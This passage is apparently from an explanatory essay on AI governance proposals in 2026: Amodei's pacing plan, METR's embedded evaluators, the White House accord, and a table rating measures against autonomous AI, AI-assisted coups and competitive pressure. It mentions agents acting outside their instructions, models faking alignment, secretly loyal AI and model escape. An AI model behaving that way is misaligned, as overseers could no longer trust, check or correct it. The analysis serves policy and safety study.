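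He gives one example of people choosing safety without a commercial incentive. Some scientists had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life and which immune systems might not recognise. Many of them then published a joint warning and abandoned the work. This shows that researchers can give up a dangerous project voluntarily, but mirror bacteria had no customers, whereas advanced AI has many.

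### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written after the summer's break-ins, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models, though not to stop training. He wanted to give safety work time to keep up, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause three years earlier would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of capable agents.

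Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had acted outside anyone's instructions. Both concern autonomous AI. The agreements would also address an uncommanded danger, since each company could slow down without expecting its rivals to overtake it. They would not stop AI from replacing workers, though they would give voters more time to respond while employers still needed their labor.

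The plan does less about people who command AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and protect American models from theft. These measures are meant to keep authoritarian governments from getting the best AI first, but they don't protect against a coup in the country that leads in AI.

Slowing releases without slowing research could even make such a coup easier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, an autonomous AI would have fewer outside systems to work with, but the people at the top of each company would have better AI than everyone else for longer.

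Anthropic had promised to take the first step by itself, and in October it gave six people from METR office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. The company says evaluators need the skill to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need independence, enough access to see how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish.

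METR's evaluators might notice if an executive had tampered with training or a model had developed its own aims. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. The evaluators would therefore have much more trouble discovering what an army or a police force was doing with Claude. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Experts told Reuters they worried about the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them.

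*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The limits on self-improvement could also help against coups, because a sudden acceleration in automated research is one way a single project could get far ahead. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

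The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. Such a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little, and audits might have no consequences. He also thinks companies, to protect their intellectual property, have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. He and Amodei both want AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

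President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It has four layers: technical controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no law, no common auditor and no single testing method.

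The accord's wording fits autonomous AI best. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also promise to monitor capabilities related to biological and chemical threats, which could help against terrorists. The accord generally aims for the technology to behave "as intended", but a secretly loyal AI does behave as intended by the person who planted the loyalty. The board committee and outside auditor might expose that person. None of the four layers limits how a president may use AI or protects people's influence over an automated economy.

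The table compares the effects these measures would probably have if companies and governments carried them out well.

| Measure | Autonomous AI | Commanded human-AI systems | Uncommanded human-AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Addresses the main cause | May make AI more useful to a usurper | Does little about competition |
| Scientist AI | Avoids agents, or checks their actions | Can still answer a plotter's questions | Does little if people rely on its advice |
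| Customer checks | Little effect | Stop some outsiders, but not leaders | Little effect |
| Rules for legitimate use and divided military command | Make it harder for one AI to control an army | Address the main cause, unless a leader removes them | Little effect |
| Shared access to AI | Gives more people the means to detect a problem, but also more chances to cause one | Reduces exclusive access | Helps citizens only if they can afford to use it |
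| Taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions | Help people keep the power to intervene | Help if the state remains accountable | Address the main cause |
| Audits for hidden goals | Can find accidental aims | Can find secret loyalties, but not prevent open ones | Little effect |
| Security of model weights | Makes escape harder | Makes theft and tampering harder, if it binds executives | Little effect |
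| Monitoring of computing power | Can reveal unauthorised agents | Can reveal large secret projects | Shows how much AI organisations use |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps while employees can see the problem | Helps while plotters need employees | Does little if nobody breaks a rule |
| One central project | Reduces racing | Makes a coup easier | Reduces domestic competition, but not rivalry between countries |
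| Published weights | Help outside researchers, but prevent a recall | Reduce exclusive access, but help small groups attack | May spread some economic power |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Gives alignment research more time | Does little about a coup in the leading country | Reduces racing and gives voters more time |
| Embedded evaluators | Can check models and training | May expose executives, but have little view of customers | Little effect |
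| White House accord | Promises controls and audits | Covers some weapons risks, but not a government's own use of AI | Leaves this danger open |
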